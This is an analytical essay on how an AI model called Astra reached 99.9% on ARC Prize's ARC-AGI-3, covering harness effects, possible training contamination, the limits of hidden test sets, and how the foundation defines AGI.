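On the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which carry over to the next turn. That is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's explanation of Sol's low score.

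TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticizes people for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. But the headline exaggerates, because Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games even when it kept its reasoning and used compaction in OpenAI's own experiment. Those features can't explain Astra's score unless Astra is also a much better model.

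The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore reflects one contribution by designers, the means of remembering earlier work. It isn't evidence that OpenAI's engineers put the rules of the secret games into the adapter. Human test-takers also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage without the adapter, and now publishes both scores.

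The gap doesn't show how much Astra had practised. The same model played under both harnesses, and anything it had learned from similar games in training could have helped it under either. The foundation had released three of the games for a preview competition in July 2025, more than a year before Astra came out, and in July 2026 OpenAI's researchers were studying the public games closely. It would take access to the training data, or another test, to find out whether Astra's training included imitations of the public games and how much they helped.

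The model also now does some of the work that people used to put into harnesses. In a separate experiment, the foundation let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra built a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. No engineer had written these tools for it. The foundation cautions that its human testers had no such tools, so the result describes Astra and its tools together.

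### Where hidden tests run out

Each time the foundation tests a commercial model, it sends the semi-private games to the company's computers, so the games become harder to keep secret the more they are used. Even if nobody keeps a copy, high scores leave little room to distinguish better systems from one another, and Astra has almost reached the maximum. The fully private games can stay secret for longer because few people have access to them, but this also means hardly anyone can check what they contain.

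A new test format restores some of the surprise until AI designers learn about it. OpenAI's engineers certainly foresaw that someone would test Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but not what each secret game would be. Astra's 99.9% therefore includes 55 unforeseen tasks if each game counts as a separate task, and none if the whole collection counts as one. Test designers don't have to settle how to count the tasks, since they only have to make the secret games different enough that preparing for the public ones doesn't help much. The quality of the test then depends on how well they keep thinking of kinds of game that the companies haven't practised.

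Keeping a test hidden also doesn't establish what it measures. A pocket calculator would get every answer right on a secret test of a million multiplications. This would be a poor test of general intelligence because a narrow machine can pass it, but recognizing that requires some prior idea of what makes a machine narrow. Mayo's criterion requires the same knowledge, since nobody can judge how likely a system is to pass without general intelligence until they have said what general intelligence is.

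ARC Prize relies on such an account to interpret Astra's result. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. The foundation calls this a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Using that definition, which doesn't mention designers, the foundation can say that 99.9% on its own hidden test isn't enough.
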